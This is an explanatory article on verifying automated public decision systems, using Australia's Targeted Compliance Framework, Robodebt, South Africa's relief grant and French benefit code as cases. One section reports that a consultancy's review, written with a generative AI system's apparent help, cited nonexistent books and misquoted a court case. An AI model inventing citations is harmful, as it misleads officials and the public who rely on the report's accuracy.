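# Verification of AI systems and the accountability of automated public decisions

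## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying a computer system means showing that its behaviour meets a stated requirement, either for every input in a defined range or to a stated degree of confidence. Welfare agencies, tax offices and immigration services use such systems to help decide who receives a benefit, whose claim an official should investigate and how much a person owes. An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or partly. Software that ranks claimants for investigation therefore takes part in the decision, even if an official signs the letter. Many public systems follow rules written by programmers, such as an income ceiling. Others use learned models, whose internal numbers are set by training on past cases. A few use language models, which read and produce text.

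### The verification problem

Nobody can check a requirement until someone has written it down exactly. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a property is one checkable requirement within it. "No household under the income limit gets a refusal" is a property. "The system treats people fairly" is not one yet. Researchers usually write a property in two halves, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe: a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the whole problem in one line:

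$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y$$

Here $f$ is the system and $x$ is an input, for instance one applicant's income, savings and household size. $X$ is the range of inputs that the claim covers, and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The claim is that the output $f(x)$ satisfies the property for every input $x$ in $X$. This is difficult to verify because the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so nobody can run the system on each of them.

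Some properties compare two inputs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that grants loans and should ignore gender and ethnicity. If $K$ is the set of features that the network may use, the requirement reads:

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in X:\quad x_i = x'_i \text{ for every } i \in K \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

Two applicants who differ only in protected attributes must get the same decision, a property known as individual fairness.

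Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a specified property for every input in the range. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof or searches for a case that violates the property. Validation is the separate task of showing that the specification suits the system's purpose and the law.

### A small example

Suppose the law entitles a household to a benefit when its monthly income is at most 1,200 euros and its savings are at most 5,000 euros. An agency has trained a model that computes a score and pays whenever the score is zero or more:

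$$\text{score} = 10 - 0.005 \times \text{income} - 0.0009 \times \text{savings}$$

The property to verify is that every household within both limits scores at least zero. A household with an income of 600 and savings of 2,000 scores 5.2 and gets its money. A household exactly at both limits scores 10 − 6 − 4.5 = −0.5 and is refused. That household is a counterexample, a specific input on which the property fails. For individual fairness, a counterexample is a pair of inputs. One counterexample is enough to refute the property. The fault is easy to miss because the wrongly refused households fill less than half of one percent of the permitted range. An official who tried 100 households spread at random over that range would have about a 63 percent chance of seeing no fault.

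The agency retrains the model, and the weight on savings falls to 0.0006. The lowest score in the range is now 10 − 6 − 3 = 1, so the property holds. A given verifier may still be unable to prove this. Suppose a fast verifier handles income only in bands of 500 euros and therefore treats the limit of 1,200 as 1,500. It computes a lowest score of 10 − 7.5 − 3 = −0.5, so it cannot prove the property. It has no counterexample either, since a household with an income of 1,500 lies outside the range, so it returns "unknown".

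This verifier is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved, because whatever holds over the wider range also holds over the narrower one. It is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many practical tools give up completeness in the same way, by checking a larger, rougher set of cases, because this is much faster on big models.

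A false proof could mislead a court, whereas an answer of "unknown" only wastes time. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verifiers, reflects this difference in its scoring: 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Papers differ slightly in how they use the terms "sound" and "complete". Liu and colleagues treat a false alarm as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. Anyone buying a tool advertised as "sound" should ask which meaning is intended.

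### Why a trained model is hard to verify

When rules are written by hand, a reviewer can compare the code with the statute, though the work can be tedious. A trained model has no written rule to compare. Training adjusts the model's numbers, often thousands or millions of them, until its outputs fit the past cases, and nobody writes down the rule that results.

Aviation engineers met this problem early because the software standard DO-178C requires them to trace each requirement down to the code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a trained network has no low-level design to trace requirements through, and quotes an aviation certification report on the consequence: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper also calls the output of such systems non-deterministic by design, which is an overstatement,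 because a network with fixed weights ordinarily returns the same output for the same input. Although such a network, as Bollig observes, follows a precise sequence of instructions and is in principle open to proof, engineers have no written design to compare it with.

That lack matters most where nobody can define the right answer. Bollig gives the example of a network that classifies pictures of animals. It is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Fraud-risk scores have much the same problem. No statute lists the patterns of data that mark a dishonest claim, which is largely why an agency would train a model. The agency can still specify parts of the model's behaviour, for instance that a claimant's nationality never changes the score. So verification of a learned model usually establishes particular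 properties, and its overall correctness has to be judged from other kinds of evidence. Eligibility rules are easier because the law supplies much of the specification.

Size is the other obstacle. The networks that researchers verify most often consist of simple units that either pass a signal on or block it, so a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows steeply in the worst case. Both obstacles are greater for language models. Dolcetti and colleagues note that the competition's test networks have from a few hundred to a few million parameters, while a large language model has hundreds of billions, and that properties of generated text are difficult even to formalise.

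### Kinds of evidence

Proof is one of several ways to support a claim about a system. The table ranks four kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest by what each would let an agency say about the benefit model.

| Evidence | What the examiner does | What the agency may then say |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over all inputs | Derives the property for the whole range | No household within the limits gets a refusal, given the assumptions of the proof |
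| Statistical guarantee | Runs a random sample of known size | With 95 percent confidence, the model wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 100 of the eligible households from which the sample came |
| Test on chosen cases | Runs cases that somebody picked | The model decided these cases correctly |
| Review of documents | Reads design papers, policies and contracts | The documents describe a system that would comply |

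Supporting the statistical claim requires a random sample of about 300 eligible households with no wrongful refusals. If households were spread evenly over the range, the faulty version of the model would pass this test about one time in four, and the agency's statement would be true, since the model would wrongly refuse fewer than 1 in 100 eligible households. But it would refuse the same kind of household every time, those closest to both limits, and the low overall error rate would not protect them.

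Tests on chosen cases can look more thorough than they are. *seL4*, an account of a landmark proof about an operating system, gives the example of a program that computes $x/y$ if $x$ is less than $y$, and $y/x$ otherwise. Two tests, with the values (4, 2) and (8, 16), run every line and every branch, yet the program still divides by zero on (0, −1) and (−1, 0). In the last stage of the project, the team found 160 bugs through proof, and only 16 of them had also turned up through testing, early use or automated inspection of the code. The gap is wide, but it comes from one project, and the count does not show how thoroughly the code had been tested.

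The ranking compares how strongly each kind of evidence supports a claim about a single property, and a weaker kind may cover more properties. For example, only someone who reads the documents will notice that the agency had no legal authority to use savings data. Proofs also rest on assumptions. The seL4 team assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code were correct, and tests on the real machine can catch a failure in any of these.

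### From program proofs to neural-network verifiers

The idea of proving things about programs is nearly as old as programming. Leroy (2021), in *Program logics, first lecture*, traces it through three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation $P\{Q\}R$, which means that if the statement $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, then $R$ will be true when it finishes. $P$ and $R$ are the precondition and postcondition of the verification problem, and the notation covers only programs that finish. Hoare also made a complaint that still applies, that programmers try a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believe that it will always work.

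Forty years passed before anyone completed a full proof of this kind for a general-purpose operating-system kernel, the part of the system that runs with complete control of the hardware. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. *seL4* reports a computer-checked proof, 200,000 lines long, that this code always follows its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to this kernel.

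In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) extended this goal to AI, seeking systems that are provably correct against mathematically specified requirements. A year later, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, one of the first verifiers to handle neural networks of practical interest. They ran it on 45 prototype networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Each network had 300 units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20. Among other things, they proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

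Verification tools have multiplied since. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) list support vector machines and boosted trees among the models that verifiers now cover. Boosted trees matter for public administration because they are widely used on tabular records. Most research, however, has focused on local robustness, the property that a small change to an input does not change the output. This property suits images, where a full specification is out of reach, but it gives a benefit claimant only a modest guarantee. The standard language for writing specifications reflected this emphasis. According to Ladner and colleagues, its first version could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, such as individual fairness. A second version, released in 2026, is more expressive. Eleven teams entered that year's competition, whose organisers still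 call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

Several related approaches have developed alongside it. Probabilistic verification assesses how likely a property is to hold when it cannot always hold. Another line of work, which includes *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), examines whether a proof still holds when a network runs on actual hardware. Runtime assurance monitors a system while it operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the "specification bottleneck", its term for the problem that safety requirements are rarely supplied in complete formal form. It proposes using large AI models to draft candidate requirements, which are then screened through consistency checks, evidence and human review. The paper deals with machines in the physical world, but programmers who work from statutes face a similar problem.

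### Accountability, and the limit of proof

Accountability is a public body's duty to answer for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes a relationship between an actor, here the agency, and a forum, such as a court, an audit office or parliament. The agency must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the agency may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, since many ombudsmen cannot impose any and still obtain redress. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For the same reason, it is not enough for an agency to post a proof on its website. The proof becomes part of an accountability relationship when a court or auditor can examine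 it, question its assumptions and act on what they find.

A claimant before such a forum may ask whether the system followed its stated rule, whether that rule is lawful, or whether the approved system made the decision in this case. Formal verification addresses the first question but leaves the third open, because a proof about a model does not establish which model ran on a given day or how the data was processed beforehand. Alberti and colleagues point out that systems commonly rescale inputs before the network receives them, and that the specification often omits this step.

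A proof can show that a system matches its specification, but it cannot in principle show that the specification is lawful or wise. Hoare's method applied only if the user's intentions "can be described rigorously", and no theorem can guarantee that the description is faithful. The seL4 team likewise denied that their proof made the kernel "secure for all purposes", and the project warns on its proofs page that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

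Suppose the statute in the benefit example counts income after tax, but the person who wrote the specification took it to mean income before tax. The verifier proves that the model pays every household with savings of up to 5,000 euros and a gross income of up to 1,200. A household with 1,500 gross, 1,150 net and savings of 5,000 applies. It scores 10 − 7.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the agency refuses it. The refusal is unlawful even though the proof is valid. No verifier will report a counterexample, because the household lies outside the range that the specification describes, so someone has to read the statute to find the error.

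## What happens when automated public decisions are not checked against their rules?

For more than two years, an automated system in Australia did not match the law it was meant to apply. In April 2022 an amendment changed what officials had to decide before they stopped a jobseeker's payment, but nobody changed the software. By July 2024 the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

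Automated decisions go wrong in three main ways. The system may not follow its stated rule, as set out in the business rules and policy guides the agency writes for its programmers and staff. The rule may conflict with the law, so that the software does what the agency wanted but the result is unlawful. Or the input data may be wrong, so that a correct program applies a lawful rule to false information about the person. The Australian scheme failed in all three ways at once.

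### "Must" becomes "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss obligations such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the policy and its computer system. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Most jobseekers deal with a contracted employment services provider, which records a demerit when they miss an obligation without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone". There, one failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, a second costs two weeks' and a third ends the payment. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

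Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act provided that the department's secretary "must" cancel in this last situation. Parliament changed "must" to "may" because, according to the explanatory memorandum, a penalty is sometimes pointless or inappropriate, for instance when someone misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official decided whether a person had a reasonable excuse for a failure. If not, the official recorded the failure, and the computer cancelled the payment at once. This was fine under a rule that the payment "must" be cancelled, because nothing remained to decide. Under a rule that it "may" be cancelled, somebody also had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. The process didn't include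 that step, and officials didn't take it on their own initiative. The Ombudsman found that every cancellation made under "may" without that step was contrary to law.

Services Australia questioned the change while DEWR was preparing the bill. In April 2021, DEWR told the agency that "may" would bring more flexibility and that it did not want processes to change. Services Australia asked for details and said a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that it understood there were no impacts on Services Australia, which asked no more questions. Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew to what extent software made these decisions, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. These decisions had been automatic since 2018, but DEWR later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support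 automation of decisions".

Quality assurance missed the error for a related reason. DEWR tested its software before each release, but it compared the code with business rules that still reflected the old law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman saw no evidence that these tests checked the system against the statute. Services Australia did check whether decisions had support in legislation, but it assumed that the automation itself was lawful. When tests are tied to software releases, a change in the statute alone also does not trigger one.

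External lawyers who were advising DEWR on another matter raised the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the warning. If the 985 unlawful decisions were spread evenly over time, about 350 came after the warning. In November, DEWR wrote in a note in its published statistics that it had "immediately stopped" the cancellations. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted in September 2023 but had no doubt that it should have acted in March 2024, from which point DEWR had chosen to leave the risk with jobseekers.

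DEWR first told the investigators that it had planned no changes because the amendments were meant to reflect existing practice. After reading the findings, it accepted all the recommendations and conceded that the law had not been sufficiently translated into decision-making and software in either the 2018 launch or the 2022 changes. Services Australia accepted the five recommendations that concerned it. The 2022 act also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards such as natural justice and freedom from bias. Three years later there was none, a failure that was harder to attribute to misunderstanding. DEWR said it was waiting for the government's wider reform of automated decision-making.

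### Rules that nobody could trace

DEWR had meanwhile hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), the department's documents listed over 370 business rules but did not consistently connect them to a provision or policy. They also mixed rules about people, such as when a penalty applies, with rules that kept the software running. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had handled one person's case. Deloitte received no record of any human exercising the discretion the act required.

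Traceability, a recorded link from each software rule to the provision that authorises it, would have helped here and requires no mathematics. Someone amending section 42AF(2) could have looked up every rule that depended on it and found the automatic cancellation among them.

The review also covered three incidents that DEWR had labelled IT defects. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) gives a combined toll of at least 1,326 people:

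- 1,165 people suffered from two faults, reported together in July 2023. The Ombudsman describes both as keeping jobseekers in the Penalty Zone for too long.
- 73 people received wrong penalties because of a new fault, found in February 2024, that DEWR had introduced while repairing the earlier ones.
- 88 people entered the Penalty Zone before anyone had completed the assessment of their capability. DEWR found this in May 2024.

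Deloitte objected to calling any of the incidents a "defect" except the botched repair. In the other two, the code ran as its designers intended, but in 2018 they had translated the policy into the wrong logic. This finding made Deloitte more confident in the software's stability and less confident in its decisions.

Deloitte says that these two original incidents went undetected for more than five years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives a different chronology for the larger one, in which DEWR's IT staff found one fault in April 2020 and the other, which followed a December 2020 policy change, in June 2021. The fixes came in August and September 2023. If the Ombudsman's chronology is right, technical staff knew about part of the problem, a fault that wrongly prolonged people's exposure to penalties, for three years before it was fixed.

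Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance about the integrity, effectiveness or appropriateness of the system's decisions. Most of the decisions may have been right, but nobody could show that they were. Despite its title, the Statement is advisory work outside Australia's auditing and assurance standards, and it offers no legal opinion.

On 24 September 2024 DEWR paused a separate type of cancellation, under section 42AM, for people who fail to get back in touch with employment services within four weeks, but another 45 people then lost their payments. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks. A proof about the cancellation rule would not have helped these people, because the running system never fully implemented the approved instruction to cancel nobody.

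### The review's own faulty citations

In August 2025 a journalist told DEWR of a welfare academic's complaint that Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Emails that DEWR released under freedom of information law show that more alleged errors were reported within days. The report quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders in *Amato*, the court case that brought down the earlier welfare scheme Robodebt. The judge's name is Davies, and according to the journalist the orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs.

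Deloitte wrote on 22 August that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list, but its correction notice of 26 September also mentions errors in the summary of *Amato*. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page that carries the report, records a second round of corrections on 3 February 2026. One error in the Statement remained after the September revision. The Statement divides a quarter's 194,670 suspensions by four instead of three to get a monthly figure of 48,667.

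How far AI caused the false citations remains unproven. Deloitte gave no cause in its August letter. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the corrected report disclosed the use of a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, which makes AI a likely source of invented titles. One entry in the reference list also ends with the department's domain name written three times, each time followed by "+2", which is how ChatGPT labels its web sources. This suggests that someone used a chatbot for references, but that entry pointed to a real document, so it does not show where the false ones came from.

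The main findings still hold because other sources support them. The count of 1,326 comes from DEWR's own figures, and the Ombudsman separately found that discretion was missing. Deloitte's account of the code, which describes thousands of lines of conflicting and duplicated fixes, deserves more caution because it relies on interviews and documents that outsiders cannot read.

### Repayment and restart

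The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) describes the people affected by the 985 decisions. First Nations people made up 46 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of 872,963.80 Australian dollars, an average of about 1,445 dollars each.

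DEWR paid only those whom it judged would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. The Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, because people who disagreed had to find evidence about events up to three years old after an error that was not theirs. The approach has some logic, since an official might lawfully have cancelled some of the payments, but it is hard to reconstruct how an official would have used a discretion that no official ever considered. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. The government then set aside 44 million dollars, which The Point (2026) reported would go largely towards human decision-makers.

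The framework is now partly back in operation. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed the section 42AM cancellations, along with suspensions for refusing work. The cancellations that Parliament made discretionary in 2022 are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, linked their return to human involvement in the decision and expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027. A draft Digital Protections Framework went out for public consultation in September 2026, but DEWR has not yet issued a final version.

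Welfare groups opposed the restart. In Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), they say that DEWR has not shown how its processes will prevent unlawful decisions, and that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in the year before the pause. Involving a person is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An official took part in all 985 unlawful decisions, but the process covered only the excuse.

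### Robodebt: a program that did as it was told

The rule behind Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, departed from the law without any software fault. Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures typically covered a whole year. The Robodebt software divided the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each.

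For example, a woman might earn 26,000 dollars in six months of work, then spend six months on benefits and correctly report no income. Averaged over the year, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The program would therefore calculate a debt as if she had failed to report 1,000 dollars in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax figure and the division would both be correct, but she would owe nothing because she earned the money before she went on benefits.

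In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in *Amato* that it could not lawfully base a debt on income averaging alone. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than 1.7 billion dollars, raised against about 433,000 people. A verifier that used averaging as its specification could have proved the program correct in every case, because it would not have checked whether averaging was lawful.

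The royal commission on Robodebt, which reported in July 2023, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes. The commission also found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Someone had therefore checked the method against the law, and officials went ahead anyway. In the jobseeker case, nobody asked the legal question until it was too late. Better record-keeping could have fixed that, but it is harder to see how it would have helped with Robodebt.

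### South Africa: a correct program with the wrong facts

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. By early 2025 it paid 370 rand a month. Software checked applicants against government databases and checked the money entering their bank accounts, and it refused people who appeared to have more than 624 rand a month. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down several of the grant's regulations, including those behind the automated checks, in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants.

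The system had two different faults. Some input data was wrong because databases were out of date, so a person could appear to have a job that had already ended. The bank check could also count a loan or a gift from a relative as income, because the regulations defined income so widely that they departed from the law. The government sought leave to appeal. Whatever the result, the two faults need different repairs, since updating the databases would not stop the system from treating a loan as income.

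Proof does not help with bad data. A verifier can show that a program's decision follows the rule for every possible database record. But an applicant's entitlement depends on their true circumstances, and the proof does not show that the record matches them.

The Australian framework had the same weakness. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' notes on jobseekers were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61 percent of Services Australia's findings that a person was not capable of meeting the requirements were due to "newly disclosed information". These people disclosed the facts in an interview, but someone less willing to describe an illness or a violent partner to a stranger on the telephone could end up in the Penalty Zone.

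### Which failures would verification have caught?

| Failure | Kind | Would verification have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations without discretion (964 people) | Rule departs from law | Only against a specification rewritten after the 2022 amendment |
| Too long in the Penalty Zone (1,165 people) | System departs from rule | Yes, if the specification came from the policy and not from the software's design |
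| Wrong penalties after a repair (73 people) | System departs from rule | Yes, if DEWR had repeated the check after the repair |
| Penalty Zone before assessment (88 people) | System departs from rule | Yes |
| Cancellations during the pause (45 people) | System departs from rule | No, this needed a control on the running system |
| Thin or missing provider records | Input data are wrong | No |
| Robodebt averaging (about 433,000 people) | Rule departs from law | No |
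| South African grant refusals | Input data are wrong, and rule departs from law | No |

The condition about the software's design matters because two of the Australian incidents came from code that matched its design. If an agency derives its specification from the design documents, it will prove only that the software matches the design, including any mistakes in it. Someone has to write the specification separately, from the statute and the policy.

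A further fault, which DEWR identified in September 2024, shows verification at its most useful. A jobseeker has 28 days to reconnect, counted from the notice of that requirement. The software counted from the notice of the original failure, which cost people two days. If $n$ is the day of the reconnection notice and $d$ the day of cancellation, the property is

$$\text{payment cancelled on day } d \;\Rightarrow\; d \geq n + 28$$

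Suppose a man is notified of his failure on 1 March and of the reconnection requirement on 3 March. He has until 31 March to reconnect, but the software cancels his payment on 29 March. A verifier would find this case, or one like it, almost immediately, but a tester who always entered the same date for both notices would never see the fault. In November 2024 DEWR was still working out how many people the fault had affected.

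The 2022 amendment is a harder case. The word "may" permits every cancellation made by a program that always cancels, so a specification that covered only outcomes would not have revealed the problem. The specification would have had to require an official to consider the person's circumstances before the computer cancelled anything.

### What a learned model would add

The Australian and South African systems ran mainly on hand-written rules. Anyone who compared the rule "no reasonable excuse, therefore cancel" with the amended section could have seen the conflict. However, DEWR's code shows that hand-written software can become almost as hard to read as a trained model.

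A learned model would have had no such line to find. If DEWR had trained one on its decisions from before April 2022, the model would have learned that every jobseeker who reached a third failure without a reasonable excuse must lose the payment, because the law then required it and every such jobseeker had lost it. Tests against past decisions would have shown excellent accuracy. Retraining after the amendment would not have helped at first, because there were no examples yet of officials using the new discretion. Repairs would also be riskier, because retraining can change a model's answers for people unaffected by the original fault, whereas a programmer can change one hand-written rule and examine what depends on it. DEWR's repair of a few rules produced wrong penalties for 73 people, and after retraining a model it would have had to check every property again.

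## How is a legal rule turned into something that can be checked?

Legislators write legal rules in prose, and someone must translate a rule into formulas before it can be verified. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, assigns this translation to the programmer, whose code must capture both the letter and the intent of the law.

### From statute to property

Suppose three sections of a statute govern the benefit in the earlier example. Section 4 entitles a household to the benefit if its income is at most 1,200 euros a month and its savings are at most 5,000 euros. Section 5 also allows the agency to pay a household with higher savings if a refusal would cause hardship. Section 9 defines income as income after tax.

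The translator starts by finding every provision that affects the decision, because a property that misses one can be clear and checkable but still wrong. The provisions can be far apart. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) shows this with section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit from selling one's main home. The opening paragraph sets no limit. A later one caps the exemption at 250,000 dollars, the next raises the cap to 500,000 for certain married couples, and another denies the exemption to anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years.

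Departmental policy needs to be treated separately from legislation. In *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrews (2022) describes the rules in public software as a mix of the two, in which policy may override the law. The law may also need a provision that lets a computer make the decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system making decisions under legislation needs express authority from that legislation.

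The next step is to separate conditions from discretion. "At most 1,200 euros" is a condition, and a program can test it. Under section 5, someone has to judge what counts as hardship and then whether to use the power to pay. A program can still detect when the question arises, which is when a household meets the income limit but has too much in savings.

Every remaining term then needs one fixed meaning. Even "two years" is ambiguous, because two years that include a leap day last 731 days. A homeowner with exactly 730 days of residence may or may not qualify under section 121. The statute does not settle this, but a US Treasury regulation accepts either 24 full months or 730 days. Programmers who never look for such a regulation will choose an answer themselves, probably without noticing.

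With $i$ for monthly income after tax and $s$ for savings, the translator can now write the properties:

$$i \le 1200 \text{ and } s \le 5000 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{pay}$$

$$i \le 1200 \text{ and } s > 5000 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refer to an official}$$

$$i > 1200 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuse}$$

The agency needs all three requirements, because a program that paid everybody would satisfy the first and a program that referred everybody would satisfy the second. Together, the three requirements assign exactly one outcome to every household.

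Finally, the translator records where each property came from and which reading of the law it assumes:

| Provision | Reading adopted | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 4 and 9 | Income means income after tax in the month before the claim | Pay within both limits, refuse above the income limit |
| Section 5 | "Hardship" and "may" require an official's judgement | Refer if only savings exceed the limit |

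The middle column matters most to a claimant's lawyer, who can dispute "the month before the claim" without reading any code. Without such a record, it is hard to trace the code back to the law. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, takes an expression from the tax administration's published source code and calls it "mission impossible" for anyone but the programmer to work out which article of law it represents.

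### Legislation written as code

Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and his co-authors presented in 2021, keeps the law and its code linked by placing each legal paragraph beside the code that implements it. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together. The language also copies the usual structure of statutes, in which a general rule comes first and exceptions follow, sometimes many pages later. Most programming languages test the special cases first, so a programmer has to rearrange the law to fit them.

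*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses a simplified income tax to show how legal exceptions can conflict. The general rate is 20 percent, but households with an income of at most 10,000 dollars pay 10 percent, and households with three or more children pay 15 percent. A family with an income of 9,000 dollars and three children meets both exceptions, and the law does not rank them. In an ordinary programming language, the program would apply whichever exception the programmer wrote first, so the family would owe either 900 or 1,350 dollars. A program written in Catala stops and reports the conflict so that lawyers can resolve it.

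Goutagny and colleagues built a tool that searches for such conflicts automatically. It runs the program on one household, such as one with 50,000 dollars and no children, and records the conditions that led to the result, in this case an income above 10,000 dollars and fewer than three children. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver, a program that finds values to fit a set of formulas, to generate a matching household. Reversing the first condition might produce a household with 9,000 dollars and no children. Reversing the second as well produces the family that meets both exceptions. The search can cover every path through the program because tax and benefit rules of this kind contain no loops.

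On the Catala version of French housing benefits, the tool generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time. It detects crashes, gaps and conflicts automatically, but not a wrong amount caused by misreading the law. To find those errors, a lawyer has to work out the right amount for each case and compare it with the program's result. At one minute per case, this would take about 3,100 hours, so in practice lawyers will check only a selection.

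### What the translation exposed

French housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about 18 billion euros a year. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates them with six methods and four formulas. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) set out to compare CNAF's code with the law. The published part was in the old business language COBOL and they found it unreadable, and CNAF had not published the newer part. So they wrote their own version from the legal texts. It covered 106 pages of law in 7,000 lines of code and took one and a half to two months of one person's work, including 50 hours of a lawyer and a programmer working together. That is far less work than the seL4 proof took, but this team translated a specification and did not prove anything about CNAF's program.

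The work revealed errors in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article from the same project, treats such errors as a normal part of writing law. Earlier, when Merigoux and his co-authors translated French family benefits into Catala, they had found a bug in the official implementation.

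The team also noticed that programmers had made choices that no one treated as legal decisions. The application form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier. The form also simplifies people's family circumstances, so a claimant whose situation fits none of the options may get a wrong decision even if the program handles every permitted answer correctly.

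Interviews with ten officials in the supervising ministries revealed that the ministries had no access to CNAF's source code. When CNAF told them that it could not implement a rule, they rewrote the rule. A regulation may therefore already reflect the limits of the software being checked against it. Few people at CNAF replied to the researchers, so this account comes mostly from the ministries.

As of March 2026, Catala had gone through two proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with the tax administration, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). The description of Inria's *catala* software package still calls it a research project. Publicodes, another French rule language, is used for several million simulations a month on public websites. But those sites include a personal carbon-footprint calculator, and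 the ones on employment and business rules give estimates, which are easier to correct than binding decisions.

Merigoux and his co-authors proved that the core steps which turn Catala code into a runnable program preserve the code's meaning. Whether the code means the same as the French statute still depends on the lawyer and the programmer who wrote it. The university's further claim that Catala gives a precise match between the legislator's intent and the program, "without distortion or approximation", is therefore too strong.

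### Properties for learned models

Since 2010, CNAF has also ranked benefit recipients by a risk score that no statute sets out how to calculate. When Lighthouse Reports examined the system in *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, more than 100,000 people a year faced special investigations, nearly seven in ten of them because of a high score. With no statute to turn into code, the specification for a model like this therefore consists of limits on its behaviour.

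Let $a$ be a protected attribute such as sex, and let $z$ be all the other inputs. The simplest requirement is that $a$ is not an input, so the model computes $f(z)$. An examiner can check this by reading the list of inputs. If the model receives $a$, the agency can require individual fairness, $f(a, z) = f(a', z)$, which means that changing the attribute alone never changes the outcome. A model that never receives the attribute meets this requirement automatically.

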